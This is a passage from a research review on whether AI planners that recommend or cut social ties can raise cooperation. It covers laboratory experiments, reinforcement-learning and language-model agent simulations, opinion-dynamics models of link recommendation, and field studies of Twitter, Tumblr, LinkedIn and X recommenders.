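### An experiment that could settle the dispute

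The encouragement rule would be a good starting point because its parts are easy to remove. A new experiment could compare four versions:

- the full rule
- the rule without new ties between cooperators and defectors
- the rule without cuts between defectors
- the rule without either

The experimenters could replace the suggestions they remove with random ones, so that every group receives about 35 a round. If early conciliation matters, cooperation should drop when defectors no longer receive offers of ties with cooperators. If cooperation stays close to 78 per cent, the planner succeeded for other reasons. With 13 groups per version, the experiment would need 832 people, who would receive about $9,800 in total at the average payment of $11.79 each. McKee and colleagues recruited 1,392 people for all their experiments.

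Another test could separate the effect of better surroundings from the effect of fear of losing money. Cutting a tie between two defectors costs neither of them anything at the time. If a planner that suggests only such cuts slows the decline in cooperation, deterrence can't be the reason. Defectors might ignore the suggestions because they have no immediate financial reason to accept them, but the experimenters could measure how often this happens.

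To test deterrence directly, the experimenters could use disengaging suggestions in every group and, in half the groups, privately compensate defectors for any income they lose with each tie. Neighbourhoods would change in all the groups, but defectors would lose money only in the uncompensated half. In the simulations in *Deconstructing Cooperation and Ostracism via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023), rewiring lets cooperators defend themselves by leaving defectors, which is another possible benefit of cutting ties and does not depend on punishing anyone.

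### Later tests on people

Nobody appears to have published a replication of the trained planner, or a test of it in groups larger than 16. Nor does anyone seem to have published a test with human participants of a newer planner that recommends ties, whether trained by reinforcement learning or based on a language model. The experiment with the encouragement rule is somewhat reassuring because it reproduced the main result with new participants, but the same team ran it with the same game. Work on trained planners was still largely at the proof-of-concept stage when Tacchetti and colleagues reviewed it in 2025.

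The closest later evidence comes from a planner that allocates money instead of ties. *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the allocation study described at the start, examined how the planner treated people who returned nothing to the common pool. It typically gave them nothing for one to five rounds, then made them a generous offer. By contrast, a rule that paid people in proportion to what they had just returned shut defectors out permanently, because someone who receives nothing has nothing to return.

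This planner punished people first and became generous later, whereas the tie planner started generous and became stricter. Tacchetti and colleagues describe another trained planner, tested on simulated agents, that first rewarded cooperation and later switched to penalising defection. The order seems to depend on the game. But both planners tested on people kept defectors in contact with the rest of the group, which gave them a chance to return to cooperating.

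Koster and colleagues also turned their planner's policy into a simple rule. It divides money roughly in proportion to past contributions until the pool is nearly full, then more equally. Participants earned about as much under this rule as under the original planner, and the money was more evenly distributed. They also found the rule fairer and easier to understand, and said they would rather play with it again. They may have preferred it partly because the researchers had explained it to them. McKee and colleagues suggest that a language model might one day explain their neural network's recommendations, but a simple rule would be much easier to explain.

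The allocation study also partly answers the paradox about training data. Koster and colleagues collected data from 453 more groups, including people who had played under the trained planner, and used it to build better simulated players. A planner trained on these players generated more income than the simple rule, but also more inequality. When people played three games in a row, their income under the new planner rose from one game to the next. McKee and colleagues' participants played only once, so we don't know whether people who played repeatedly would come to trust a tie planner or learn to exploit it.

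More recent studies have taken other approaches. In 2026, Oin and colleagues trained a graph neural network to allocate resources among simulated players. Huq, Claggett and Shirado (2025), in *From Social Division to Cohesion with AI Message Suggestions*, tested a language model on 557 people discussing political controversies, but the model suggested messages, not ties. *Social Behavior Among Autonomous AI* (2026) has language models play the five- and ten-cent game.

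Kobe University (2025) describes a study of more than 2,000 students in China in which cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma was 14 per cent when players had to treat all their neighbours alike, and over 80 per cent when everyone could choose separately for each neighbour. In McKee and colleagues' experiment, players could single out a defector only by cutting the tie. A planner's suggestions about whom to drop may make much less difference where people can already respond to each neighbour individually.

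## What simulated populations show

McKee and colleagues' participants played 15 rounds in groups of 16, whereas platforms recommend ties to millions of people for years. Simulations can partly make up for this difference in scale and duration. A researcher can run one for thousands of steps, then change a single rule and rerun it with the same population to see what difference the change makes. Some simulations model how players learn to cooperate when ties can change, and others model how recommendations affect a whole network. All of them work out the consequences of assumptions about people, so they can show that a mechanism is possible but not that it operates in real groups.

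### Whether ostracism creates cooperation

Shirado and Christakis's disengaging bots worked in groups where most people cooperated from the start. *Deconstructing Cooperation and Ostracism via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* uses simulations to test whether cutting ties would also work on players who start with no inclination to cooperate.

Two programs play each other in episodes of ten steps. If both cooperate, each earns 1, and if both defect, each earns 0. If only one cooperates, that player loses 1 and the other earns 2, so b/c is 2, as in the experiments. Each program has one neural network that decides whether to cooperate and another that decides whether to keep the tie. Both networks learn from the program's own earnings over 200,000 episodes. Either player can cut the tie, but both must choose to restore it, and neither earns anything while it is cut.

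In some conditions the researchers fixed part of one player's behaviour and let the programs learn the rest. They ran each condition 15 times. The table shows whether the pair learned to cooperate.

| What one player always does | No rewiring | Rewiring every second step | Rewiring every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing fixed | No | No | No |
| Cooperates | No | No | Often, after a dip |
| Plays tit-for-tat | Usually | Usually, but slowly | Yes, quickly |
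| Drops defectors and keeps cooperators | No | No | No |

Players who always cooperated learned on their own to ostracise defectors if they could rewire at every step. They sought a tie 63.4 per cent of the time after their partner had cooperated, but only 39.9 per cent of the time after a defection. In these simulations, ostracism protected existing cooperation but did not create it. When a player had the same habit from the outset but was still free to defect, both players soon defected, and neither learned the value of a cooperative partner.

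This fits the theory of fast-changing ties, in which cooperation spreads only if it starts at a high enough level. Suggestions to disengage might therefore do little for a group in which nearly everyone already defects. But in a pair, a cooperator who leaves a defector has nobody better to turn to, whereas a few cooperators in a larger population could find one another.

### Populations of language models

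Researchers have also used language models as players. A prompt describes the game and the recent choices, and the model's reply counts as its move.

*Social Behavior Among Autonomous AI* placed eight such agents in the five- and ten-cent game for 16 rounds. After each round, agents could drop a neighbour or add someone new, knowing what that agent had just done. Groups running only Mistral cooperated every time, while groups running only Phi-3 cooperated 32 to 43 per cent of the time, depending on the starting network. Cooperation in groups running only Gemma 3 ranged from 19 per cent on a highly clustered network to 76 per cent on a random one.

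The paper attributes the higher cooperation to the random structure, but the number of ties could also explain it. In the sessions that mixed different models, agents on the random network started with 2.5 ties on average, compared with 6.25 on the clustered one. Cooperating in the first round therefore cost them about 13 cents of their starting dollar instead of 31. The experiment also cannot show whether changing ties helped, because agents could change ties in every condition.

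Cooperation depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. Agents cooperated 65 per cent of the time with neutral instructions, 93 per cent when told to maximise society's wealth, and 89 per cent when told to maximise their own. A selfish player who thinks ahead might cooperate to keep its neighbours, but the models may simply have reacted to the phrasing.

Qiu (2025), in *NetworkGames*, kept the ties fixed and varied the players' personalities. Qiu gave fifty agents running on a small Llama model prompts based on the Myers-Briggs personality types, and each agent could treat each neighbour differently. In games between pairs, "feeling" types cooperated 76 per cent of the time and "thinking" types 22 per cent. On networks with a mixture of types, cooperation was highest when everyone had four neighbours in a regular pattern, and it fell as Qiu replaced more of these ties with random long-distance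 ones. Qiu argues that cooperation fell because these shortcuts exposed clusters of cooperators to exploitation.

On an uneven network, changing the personalities of the best-connected tenth of agents raised cooperation from 28 to 67 per cent. Part of this increase may occur simply because agents with more neighbours make more of the decisions. Network shape may also affect these agents more than it affected the people in Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues' experiment.

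### A manager that controls information

In *Instigating Cooperation among LLM Agents using Adaptive Information Modulation*, Chen, Ilami and colleagues (2024) used reinforcement learning to train a manager that controlled what players knew instead of whom they met. Twenty agents running on Llama 3 played with their neighbours on random networks that stayed fixed for 20 steps. After the first step, every agent saw its own last move and its partner's. The manager could also show an agent the long-run record of its partner or of its neighbours in general. The comparison groups received the same kind of information throughout.

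| What agents saw | Average cooperation | Cooperation at the last step |
|---|---|---|
| Whatever the manager chose | 88% | 100% |
| Last moves and the neighbours' general record | 76% | 88% |
| Last moves only | 62% | 80% |
| Last moves and the partner's record | 11% | 4% |

The manager clearly beat the fixed rules, but these agents were easy to lead towards cooperation. In preliminary tests where they saw only the last moves, they always cooperated after mutual cooperation, never after one player had exploited the other, and 49 per cent of the time after mutual defection. Two such agents that have both defected therefore have a 24 per cent chance (0.49 × 0.49) of both cooperating next, after which they keep cooperating. Cooperation thus tends to build up by chance, whereas among people on fixed networks it usually declines. The manager sped up a process that was already under way, and people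 would probably be much harder for it to influence.

The starting level of cooperation also depended on the prompt. The agents always defected until Chen and colleagues added a sentence asking them to act as if they were taking part in the scenario. About half then cooperated.

### Whether language models play like people

*Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues, 2026) compared language models with the people in the large Spanish experiment. The agents took the participants' positions on the grid and the uneven network, with the same ties and payoffs. The nine models tested on the grid behaved very differently from one another, so the researchers continued with a version of Llama 4, which was closest to the human average.

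The language model's averages looked fairly human. Cooperation fell early and then levelled off at similar levels on both networks, although it averaged 29 per cent on the grid, where people had averaged 37 per cent. But the individual agents were too alike. On the grid, the standard deviation of their cooperation rates was 0.07, compared with 0.17 among people. On the uneven network, the language model was further from the human spread than a crude model in which everyone cooperates at random with the same probability.

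The agents' responses to their neighbours were even less realistic. After cooperating, agents on the grid differed from people by an average of 39 percentage points in their chance of cooperating again. After defecting, they responded to their neighbours' cooperation in the opposite direction from people. Replacing a fifth of the agents with players who chose at random improved some averages but did not correct these responses.

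Such errors matter a great deal for a planner, because a simulated population could match the average level of cooperation and still react wrongly to a new tie. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues warn that a model may reproduce an overall trend but be unsuitable for designing interventions. McKee and colleagues reduced this risk by fitting their simulated players to people's choices.

Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, ran a ten-round public goods game with Qwen 2.5 models of six sizes. People in this game typically start by contributing about half of their tokens and then give less over time. At every size, the models' contributions stayed flat or rose, and the models did not defect in the last round even when the prompt identified it. A planner tested on these agents could appear to prevent a decline in contributions that would not have happened without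 it.

People and models also respond differently to changing partners. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (Gao and Raffo, 2026) used data from an earlier experiment in which people cooperated 56 per cent of the time with a fixed partner but only 28.5 per cent when partners kept changing. Of the five small models tested, Qwen cooperated every time in both conditions, and Phi cooperated more with changing partners (50 per cent) than with a fixed one (28 per cent). Each model played only 100 rounds in each condition, so the exact percentages mean little.

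*Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) lists fifteen studies that compare language models with people in strategic games, all of which report at least one measurable difference. These differences go in both directions, so a simple correction would not remove them. In one of the studies, GPT-3.5 cooperated in 65 per cent of single-round prisoner's dilemmas, while people cooperated in 37 per cent. But *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) reports that models trained to reason at length become free-riders in public goods games.

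Many of these comparisons used small or older models. Newer models might imitate people better, but Teo cites studies in which more capable models played more like the perfectly rational players of game theory, and therefore less like people.

### How recommendations can split a network

Simulations of link recommendation usually model opinions rather than cooperation, but the feedback is similar. A person's neighbours influence their opinions, which affect whom the software recommends next. *Link recommendation algorithms and dynamics of polarization in online social networks* (Santos, Lelkes and Levin, 2021) models this process with recommendations based on shared contacts. *Combining opinion and structural similarity in link recommendations to counter extreme polarization* (Dantas Franco, Couto and colleagues, 2026) adds recommendations based on similar opinions.

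Each round of their model has four steps:

1. The software recommends one new contact to each user in turn. With probability ρ it chooses by similarity of opinion, and otherwise by the number of shared contacts.
2. The user accepts, and the new tie forms.
3. The user drops one existing tie at random, so the total number of ties stays the same.
4. After everyone has had a turn, all users update their opinions at once.

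An opinion is a number. Zero is neutral, the sign shows which side of the issue a person is on, and larger values are more extreme. The update rule is

new opinion = 0.99 × old opinion + 0.1 × average of tanh(0.3 × each neighbour's opinion)

Opinions fade by one per cent a round unless neighbours reinforce them. A tanh function keeps each neighbour's influence between −1 and 1, however extreme the neighbour is. Suppose Nina's opinion is 2 and her three neighbours hold opinions of 4, 4 and −1. Her opinion rises to 2.03. If she had first swapped the dissenting neighbour for another with an opinion of 4, it would have risen to 2.06. This tiny difference can build up over more than a thousand rounds, and opinions can reach 10.

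Everyone ends up agreeing when the software weakly favours people with similar opinions, but the population splits into opposing camps when the preference is strong. At a strength of 1, halving the distance between someone's opinion and the user's makes the software about twice as likely to recommend that person, and at a strength of 3, about eight times as likely.

Recommendations based on opinion cause a split at a strength of about 1, and typically produce two groups of similar size with no ties between them. Recommendations based on shared contacts cause a split only at a greater strength, and tend to produce one large majority and many small, isolated groups.

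Agreement can be a bad outcome in this model, because the whole population can drift to the same extreme. Dantas Franco and colleagues found that when the software strongly favoured similar opinions, views were least extreme if it also gave some weight to shared contacts (ρ between 0.5 and 0.75). Two camps formed but remained connected. A planner that only minimised disagreement would choose unanimous extremism over this result.

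Someone who controls ties could also use them to spread a particular opinion. *Speaking of Opinions* (Estrada, Glendinning and Nugent, 2026) reviews mathematical models in which a controller tries to bring a whole population to a chosen view, including one in which the controller can change only the network. In the basic model, people move towards the opinions of those they interact with, so rearranging ties cannot push anyone beyond the most extreme opinion already present, whereas advertising that acts directly on opinions can lead people to any target opinion.

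### Who gains from recommended ties

Recommendations can also affect who hears about jobs. *Inducing Efficient and Equitable Professional Networks through Link Recommendations* (Dwork, Hays and colleagues, 2025) analyses a population with a privileged and an unprivileged group. Everyone needs one opportunity, such as a job, but some people receive several and pass the extra ones to randomly chosen contacts. Forming a tie takes effort from both people unless the platform recommends it. The paper covers every equilibrium, meaning every network in which nobody wants to drop a tie and no two people both want to add one.

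For someone with a single contact, the expected payoff is

1 − p₀(1 − s) − cost of the tie

where p₀ is the chance of receiving no opportunity directly and s is the chance that the contact passes one on. Suppose privileged people receive two opportunities with probability 0.75 and otherwise none, while unprivileged people receive two with probability 0.10. An ordinary tie costs 0.17.

Two privileged people will connect, because each gains 0.25 × 0.75, or about 0.19. An unprivileged person would gain 0.90 × 0.75, or about 0.68, from a privileged contact, but the privileged person would gain only 0.25 × 0.10, or about 0.03, and so refuses. Two unprivileged people would gain 0.09 each, which is less than the tie costs. The table gives the expected payoffs when the two groups are equally large.

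| Arrangement | Privileged | Unprivileged | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No platform | 0.750 | 0.100 | 0.425 |
| Platform without recommendations | 0.768 | 0.100 | 0.434 |
| One recommended tie within each person's group | 0.938 | 0.190 | 0.564 |
| One recommended tie across groups | 0.775 | 0.775 | 0.775 |

A platform that makes no recommendations helps only the privileged, even though nobody in the model prefers their own group for its own sake. Recommending ties across groups gives the best average outcome because fewer opportunities go to people who already have one. The groups end up exactly equal only because this example gives people either two opportunities or none. The privileged would still prefer recommendations within their own group, so not everyone would support the policy that is best on average and for the worst-off.

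Dwork and colleagues prove that cross-group recommendations raise both the average and the lowest payoff, compared with making no recommendations, if the population is large and the unprivileged group is no larger than the privileged one. Unprivileged people must also be very likely to receive no opportunities directly, privileged people must be likely to receive at least one, and the cost of a tie must fall within a certain range. Adding more recommendations can reduce welfare, because several contacts may send opportunities to the same person, who can use only one.

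This result does not carry over directly to the cooperation game. In the model, people lose nothing by passing on a spare job, so nobody has a reason to defect. They also choose at random which contact to help, whereas in real life they might favour friends or members of their own group.

Dantas Franco and colleagues cite work by Bachmann and colleagues (2025) in which ties formed through shared contacts reduced segregation but widened the gap between well-connected and poorly connected people. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) includes simulations of five recommendation algorithms on artificial networks. The minority's visibility depended on the algorithm, the size of the minority and how strongly people preferred contacts from their own group. An algorithm that is fair to minorities in one community may therefore be unfair to them in another.

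### Comparing simulations with real platforms

Koley and Digrajkar (2025), in *A Simulation Framework for Studying Recommendation-Network Co-evolution in Social Platforms*, built a simulator in which users post, read recommended content and decide whom to follow. They set its parameters using data from Mastodon, and the simulated network's structural measures then came within 4 to 6 per cent of Bluesky's. This is a demanding check by the field's standards, but a simulator that matches a network's structure may still wrongly predict the effects of a new recommendation policy.

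Koley and Digrajkar's main experiments simulated only 100 users. Starting recommendations at step 10 instead of step 40 changed clustering by about 10 per cent, although the paper is inconsistent about whether the earlier start raised or lowered it. With 5,000 users, the difference shrank to 6 per cent. They present such figures as illustrations of trade-offs, not forecasts.

The researchers used simple behavioural rules instead of language models partly to save money. They estimated that running their 18 settings with language-model agents would cost about $50,000. Simple rules also let a researcher change one behaviour at a time, whereas changing a language model's instructions may alter several at once.

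Even in simple models, the choice of rules can decide the result. *Control over Recommendation Algorithms in Heterogeneous Modular Systems with Dynamic Opinions* describes work by Mäs and Bischofberger, who found that whether personalisation polarises a simulated population depends largely on how the model assumes people change their minds. Dantas Franco and colleagues deliberately chose a rule under which only the recommender can cause polarisation. This isolates the recommender's effect but leaves out everything else that divides people, so the model cannot be used to estimate how much of the polarisation on a real platform comes from recommendations.

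The most striking predictions of these simulations have the weakest evidence from real users. *Consensus or conflict*, a 2026 review, finds the most direct support for effects on what people see, and less for feedback loops and changes in attitudes. The YouTube experiments in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* found little polarisation. But the simulations of link recommendation ran for 1,200 steps or more, and a short experiment cannot rule out changes that build up so slowly.

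## What friend and follower recommendations do to real networks

Large platforms have suggested contacts to their users for more than fifteen years, so researchers can check some of the simulations' predictions against real networks. Studies of Twitter (now X), Tumblr and LinkedIn show that these suggestions change who is connected to whom, and on LinkedIn they also affected which employers people moved to. None of the studies measured whether people became more cooperative.

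### How a recommender chooses people

A link recommender usually collects candidates, ranks them by how likely the user is to accept or interact with them, and shows the top few. Most candidates are contacts of the user's contacts. Dantas Franco and colleagues note that Meta, X and LinkedIn all mention shared connections and common interests in their 2026 public explanations.

Suppose Nina follows ten accounts. Four of them follow Omar and one follows Pia, so a simple recommender would rank Omar above Pia. Twitter's "Who to Follow" feature worked roughly like this and showed three suggestions at a time. *WTF* (Gupta, Goel and colleagues, 2013) reports that the feature created millions of ties a day. Tumblr asks new users to pick topics, then relies more on shared contacts as they follow more blogs.

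When LinkedIn ran the experiments described below, its "People You May Know" feature combined three predictions: whether the user would send an invitation, whether the other person would accept it, and how much the two would then interact. None of these concerns how people treat each other. Someone who never returns favours can still rank highly if she shares many contacts with the user and accepts invitations.

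### More ties, especially for popular accounts

Twitter began rolling out its "Who to Follow" suggestions on 30 July 2010, and all its users had them within about a week. In *The Effect of Recommendations on Network Structure*, Su, Sharma and Goel (2016) treated the launch as a natural experiment and compared the weeks before and after it. Counting clicks on the suggestions would have mismeasured their effect, because people might have followed some of those accounts anyway, or noticed a suggestion and followed the account later.

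| New ties on Twitter | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Number per day | 7.7 million | 9.5 million |
| Went to accounts with 10,000 followers or fewer | 75% | 71% |
| Eventually became mutual | 38% | 36% |
| Joined people who already shared a contact | 72% | 75% |

Accounts of every size gained followers faster than before, but larger accounts benefited more. The rate rose by about 15 per cent for accounts with fewer than 10,000 followers and by about 50 per cent for those with more than 100,000.

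Su and colleagues explain this with a simplified recommender that takes two random steps. It picks an account that the user follows, then recommends a random account that this one follows. If ties are random apart from how many each person has, the chance of recommending a particular person is approximately

that person's followers / all follow ties in the network

Someone with twice as many followers gets twice as many recommendations. If people accepted all suggestions equally often, this would add the same percentage to everyone's followers, say 0.05 per cent a day. Before the recommender launched, accounts with a few hundred followers were growing by about 0.3 per cent a day, so they would grow about 17 per cent faster. Accounts with over a million followers were growing more slowly, by only 0.1 per cent a day, so the same addition would make them grow 50 per cent faster. In data from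 2015, people also accepted suggestions of the most popular accounts more than three times as often as the average suggestion.

Twitter didn't randomise the launch, but the jump was abrupt and the company released no other major product at the time, so the recommender very probably caused it. The long-term effect is less certain, because some of these ties might have formed later anyway.

Recommendations made without an algorithm can also favour popular people. In June 2024 the social network Bluesky introduced "starter packs", lists of accounts that any user can make and newcomers can follow all at once. *Bootstrapping Social Networks* (2025) examined about 335,000 packs and found that the benefits went mostly to the people on the lists, which might make already popular users even more popular. At their peak, the packs accounted for up to 43 per cent of daily follows, according to *Who Belongs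 Together?* (2026).

Like Twitter's recommender, McKee and colleagues' planner gave some people many more ties than others, but the extra ties went to people who cooperated rather than to people who already had many followers.

### Recommended and spontaneous ties on Tumblr

Aiello and Barbieri (2017), in *Evolution of Ego-networks in Social Media with Link Recommendations*, compared follows prompted by Tumblr's recommender with those users made on their own. They counted a follow as recommended if it came shortly after the suggestion appeared on the user's screen. The typical recommended blog had about ten times as many followers as the typical spontaneous choice, and its contacts overlapped four times as much with the user's.

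Aiello and Barbieri found that people who took blog recommendations made more varied choices than people who did not. They were testing whether recommenders make people's networks more alike by sending everyone to the same popular blogs. They looked for users who had registered within 30 days of each other and had first followed the same blogs in the same order, then compared the next choice of those who took a recommendation with the next choice of those who did not. The comparison covered some 25,000 groups. Their measure of variety runs from 0, if everyone in a group picks the same blog, to 1, if everyone picks a different one.

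This is compatible with the results from Twitter. New users tend to follow popular accounts even without recommendations, and Tumblr reshuffles its suggestions at random, so similar users see different popular blogs. But variety here means only that similar people follow different blogs, which could all express the same opinions. Users also decided whether to take a recommendation, so those who did may already have had more unusual tastes.

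Aiello and Barbieri also found that a typical user's network takes shape within the first month and the first 50 to 100 follows, so suggestions may matter most to newcomers. *An Experimental Study of Structural Diversity in Social Networks* (2019) describes an experiment that randomised which accounts Twitter suggested to new users, to vary how closely connected their contacts were to one another. Among users who followed exactly the 20 suggested accounts, networks changed as intended. Among those who ended up following 30 accounts, networks differed little between groups, because these users had mixed Twitter's suggestions with accounts they found themselves. Players in McKee and colleagues' study could not do this, since they could change their ties only when the trained planner suggested a change.

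### LinkedIn's experiments with job contacts

The best evidence that recommended ties affect people's lives comes from experiments at LinkedIn. In 2015 and 2019, the company randomly assigned more than 20 million members to different versions of "People You May Know". Some versions led members to form more ties with people they shared few contacts with, and others led to fewer such ties. Members formed about two billion new ties in the 2019 experiments alone. The experiments later drew ethical complaints.

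The researchers measured the strength of a tie in two ways. One was the number of messages the pair exchanged. The other was the overlap between their contacts,

M / (D₁ + D₂ − M − 2)

where M is the number of contacts they share and D₁ and D₂ are their total numbers of contacts. Two people with 101 contacts each, 50 of them shared, score 50/150, or one third. A tie counted as having passed on a job if one person joined a company where the other had already been working at least a year earlier, and the two had been connected for at least a year by then.

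Moderately weak ties were the most useful when tie strength was measured by shared contacts. The chance that a new tie would lead to a job rose with the number of shared contacts up to about ten, then fell. When strength was measured by messages instead, the weakest ties were the most useful. Members could ignore the suggestions, so the researchers estimated these effects only from differences in ties caused by the random assignment. Ordinary correlations in the same data made stronger ties appear more useful. Observational studies of networks can therefore get even the direction of an effect wrong, which is a reason for caution about the Tumblr results.

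Telling someone about a job is a form of help, so these experiments come closer to measuring cooperation than any other study of recommended ties. But the data do not show whether the person who already worked at the company did anything. She might have mentioned a vacancy or put in a good word, or the other person might have noticed the company on her profile. The researchers also found that the different versions had no considerable effect on how much members posted, commented or sent messages. This suggests that the new ties did not make people more active in general, though activity is a poor measure of helpfulness.

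Even if the contacts did help, telling someone about a vacancy usually takes little effort, whereas helping in the network cooperation game costs money.

### Political sorting with and without an algorithm

A recommender could treat everyone alike and still produce a divided network, because people accept some ties more readily than others. Mosleh, Martel and colleagues (2021), in *Shared partisanship dramatically increases social tie formation in a Twitter field experiment*, created eight accounts that posed as Democratic or Republican supporters. They randomly assigned an account from one party or the other to follow each of 842 politically active users. Users were nearly three times as likely to follow back an account from their own party, a difference of about nine percentage points. Democrats and Republicans showed this preference equally. The team had planned to reach 6,000 users, but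 after two days Twitter stopped the accounts from following anyone else.

The accounts in the experiment approached users directly, so it tested people's preferences rather than a recommender. It suggests that people may refuse a tie that a planner proposes with a cooperative stranger because of the stranger's politics. Players in the laboratory games knew little about each other beyond recent choices, so they had no such reason to refuse.

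*Echo Chambers in the Age of Algorithms* (2024) tested Twitter's recommender using accounts the researchers controlled. Accounts that followed the recommender's suggestions ended up in denser, more reciprocal and less fragmented networks than accounts that chose whom to follow through social endorsement. This was true for both political parties. Cooperators in the laboratory also formed dense clusters, but a dense network on Twitter may contain people who share interests or opinions and have never helped each other.

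Platforms can also change users' ties without recommending new ones. X's chronological feed shows only posts from accounts a user follows, while its algorithmic feed also shows posts from other accounts. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, randomly assigned nearly 5,000 American users to one of the two feeds for about seven weeks in 2023. They could see whom about half of these users followed afterwards.

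Among people who had been using the chronological feed, 11.7 per cent of those who switched to the algorithmic feed followed conservative accounts at the end, compared with 8.0 per cent of those who stayed. Among people who had been using the algorithmic feed, about 10 per cent did, whether or not they switched. Gauthier and colleagues think people keep following the accounts they discovered through the algorithm, so turning it off does not undo its effects. The first comparison is based on only about 550 people, who had all chosen a feed that was not the default and may differ from other users.

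If ties outlast the software that prompted them, a planner might need to run only for a while. The later rounds with Shirado and Christakis's single bot also suggested this. But the planner's mistakes would also remain after it stopped.

### The missing evidence on cooperation

The table sets out what each study changed and what it measured.

| Study | What differed between people or periods | Randomised? | Main outcomes |
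|---|---|---|---|
| Su and colleagues | Whether Twitter recommended accounts | No | New ties, followers, mutual ties |
| Aiello and Barbieri | Whether a user took a recommendation | No | Variety of the next follow |
| *An Experimental Study of Structural Diversity in Social Networks* | Which accounts Twitter suggested to newcomers | Yes | Network structure, whether users stayed |
| LinkedIn's experiments | Mix of strong and weak ties | Yes | Job applications, job moves |
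| Mosleh and colleagues | Party of the account that followed a user | Yes | Following back |
| *Echo Chambers in the Age of Algorithms* | How research accounts chose whom to follow | Researchers controlled the accounts | Network structure, popularity of contacts |
| Gauthier and colleagues | Type of feed | Yes | Political attitudes, accounts followed |

None of these studies measured cooperation, trust or mutual help, and nobody appears to have published a field study of recommended ties that does. Following someone back takes only a click and may bring the other person almost nothing, even though it looks like reciprocity. Gauthier and colleagues measured how warmly people felt towards each political party, and found that neither switch significantly affected the gap between those feelings. Warmth towards a party is different from willingness to help a particular person. Han and colleagues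 list the effect of algorithmically chosen ties on social norms among the questions researchers still need to answer.

The field studies therefore support only part of the case for a planner. They show that software can change real networks on a very large scale and that the new ties can matter to people. No one yet knows whether recommended ties would make people more cooperative outside the laboratory.

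### Why the laboratory results may not carry over

A user on a platform gains almost nothing by unfollowing an unhelpful account, because she can scroll past its posts, whereas a cooperator in the laboratory game saves money by dropping a defector. Suggestions to cut ties might therefore achieve much less there than they did in the laboratory.

People also have far more ties online. In LinkedIn's 2019 experiments, members in the United States averaged roughly 400 to 650 connections, depending on their state. Taken literally, the simple rule for static networks would require the benefit of helping to be hundreds of times the cost. But people cannot give that many contacts equal attention. Suppose someone with 500 contacts divides half her time equally among ten of them and the other half equally among the remaining 490. Her effective degree, as defined in the theory of uneven ties, is about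 39 instead of 500. That is still far above the benefit-to-cost ratio of 2 in the experiments, but adding another contact she rarely speaks to would hardly change it.

The recommenders in these studies only suggest new ties. When software in the laboratory did the same, cooperation collapsed. Friend recommendations won't necessarily have this effect, because people on a platform can help one contact and ignore another.

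Many platform ties also run in only one direction. On Twitter, fewer than four in ten new follows ever became mutual, whereas every tie in the game lets both people help or disappoint each other. Someone with a million followers loses almost nothing if one leaves, so the threat of losing a tie gives them little reason to behave better.

A planner also has to know who cooperates, but a platform mostly records clicks, messages and follows, and ranks people by how likely they are to produce more of this activity. A team at work probably resembles the game more closely than a network of followers does, because each working relationship takes time and colleagues can see who does their share.

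### Who could test it

Platforms could run the missing experiment most easily because they already control the recommendations. But Condom-Tibau, Puccetti and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Platform Field Experiments* that platforms seldom publish their own tests, which often serve narrow commercial aims. They add that platforms rarely work with outside academics and choose their partners very selectively.

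The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to explain the main parameters of their recommender systems and to let users change or opt out of personalisation based on profiling, and auditors check whether platforms comply. *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) found that the audit reports on Facebook and Instagram were nearly identical in their methods and conclusions, even though people use the two platforms differently. It also warns that auditors who check a system's output at a single point in time may miss broader social effects. Such checks could not show whether people become more helpful after months of recommended ties, and no published audit under the Act seems to have examined this.

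Open platforms offer a more promising route. Condom-Tibau and colleagues explain that on Bluesky, outside researchers can build their own recommendation systems and apps for real users without the company's cooperation. A team could recruit communities whose members often ask one another for advice, and randomly assign each community to one of three conditions:

- no added recommendations
- suggestions based on shared contacts
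- suggestions of people who have recently answered others' questions

The researchers could then measure what share of requests receive a useful answer and how many different people provide them. Comparing the two kinds of suggestion would help separate the effect of having more ties from the effect of having ties with people who are more helpful, as McKee and colleagues did with their neutral planner. After a few months, the team could invite members to play the network cooperation game with their new contacts for real money.

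An experiment that randomises individuals within a community could miss much of the effect of the suggestions, because if one member becomes more helpful, everyone around her benefits, including people who saw different suggestions. Randomising whole communities instead would require many more participants.

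## What the planner should be told to maximise

Platforms rank people by how likely they are to click or accept, whereas the planners in the laboratory were meant to increase cooperation. Cooperation can mean the share of people who cooperate, the amount of help they give, or how much they benefit from it. These goals can require different networks, even in a group of four.

### Three networks with the same cooperation rate

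Suppose Ana, Ben and Cal cooperate and all have ties with one another, while Dee defects. Cooperating costs five cents per neighbour and gives each neighbour ten, as before. The planner decides only who has a tie with Dee. The table shows what each person earns per round, in dollars.

| Dee's ties | Ana | Ben | Cal | Dee | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.30 |
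| Ana only | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| Ana, Ben and Cal | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.45 |

The cooperation rate is 75 per cent in every row, so a planner that maximises it has no reason to prefer one network to another. A planner that maximises total income would connect everyone. One that minimises inequality would connect Dee to Ana only, which gives a Gini coefficient of 0.11, compared with 0.25 when Dee is isolated and 0.42 when everyone is connected. (The Gini coefficient is 0 when everyone has the same amount and close to 1 when one person has nearly everything.) A planner meant to reward cooperators would isolate Dee, because that is the only network in which they all earn more than she does.

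The cooperation rate can reach 100 per cent without anyone helping anyone. If the planner cuts every tie, cooperating costs nothing, so all four players can cooperate and earn zero. The rules in McKee and colleagues' experiment allowed this. A milder version is more likely in practice, since cutting ties makes cooperating cheaper. The number of ties did fall at first with Shirado and Christakis's disengaging bots.

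Total income avoids this problem because it depends on how much help people give:

group income per round = (b − c) × number of cooperators × their average number of ties

Under McKee and colleagues' trained planner, groups averaged about 12.4 cooperators with 12.4 ties each, and so earned roughly $7.70 a round. Sixteen fully connected cooperators would earn $12.

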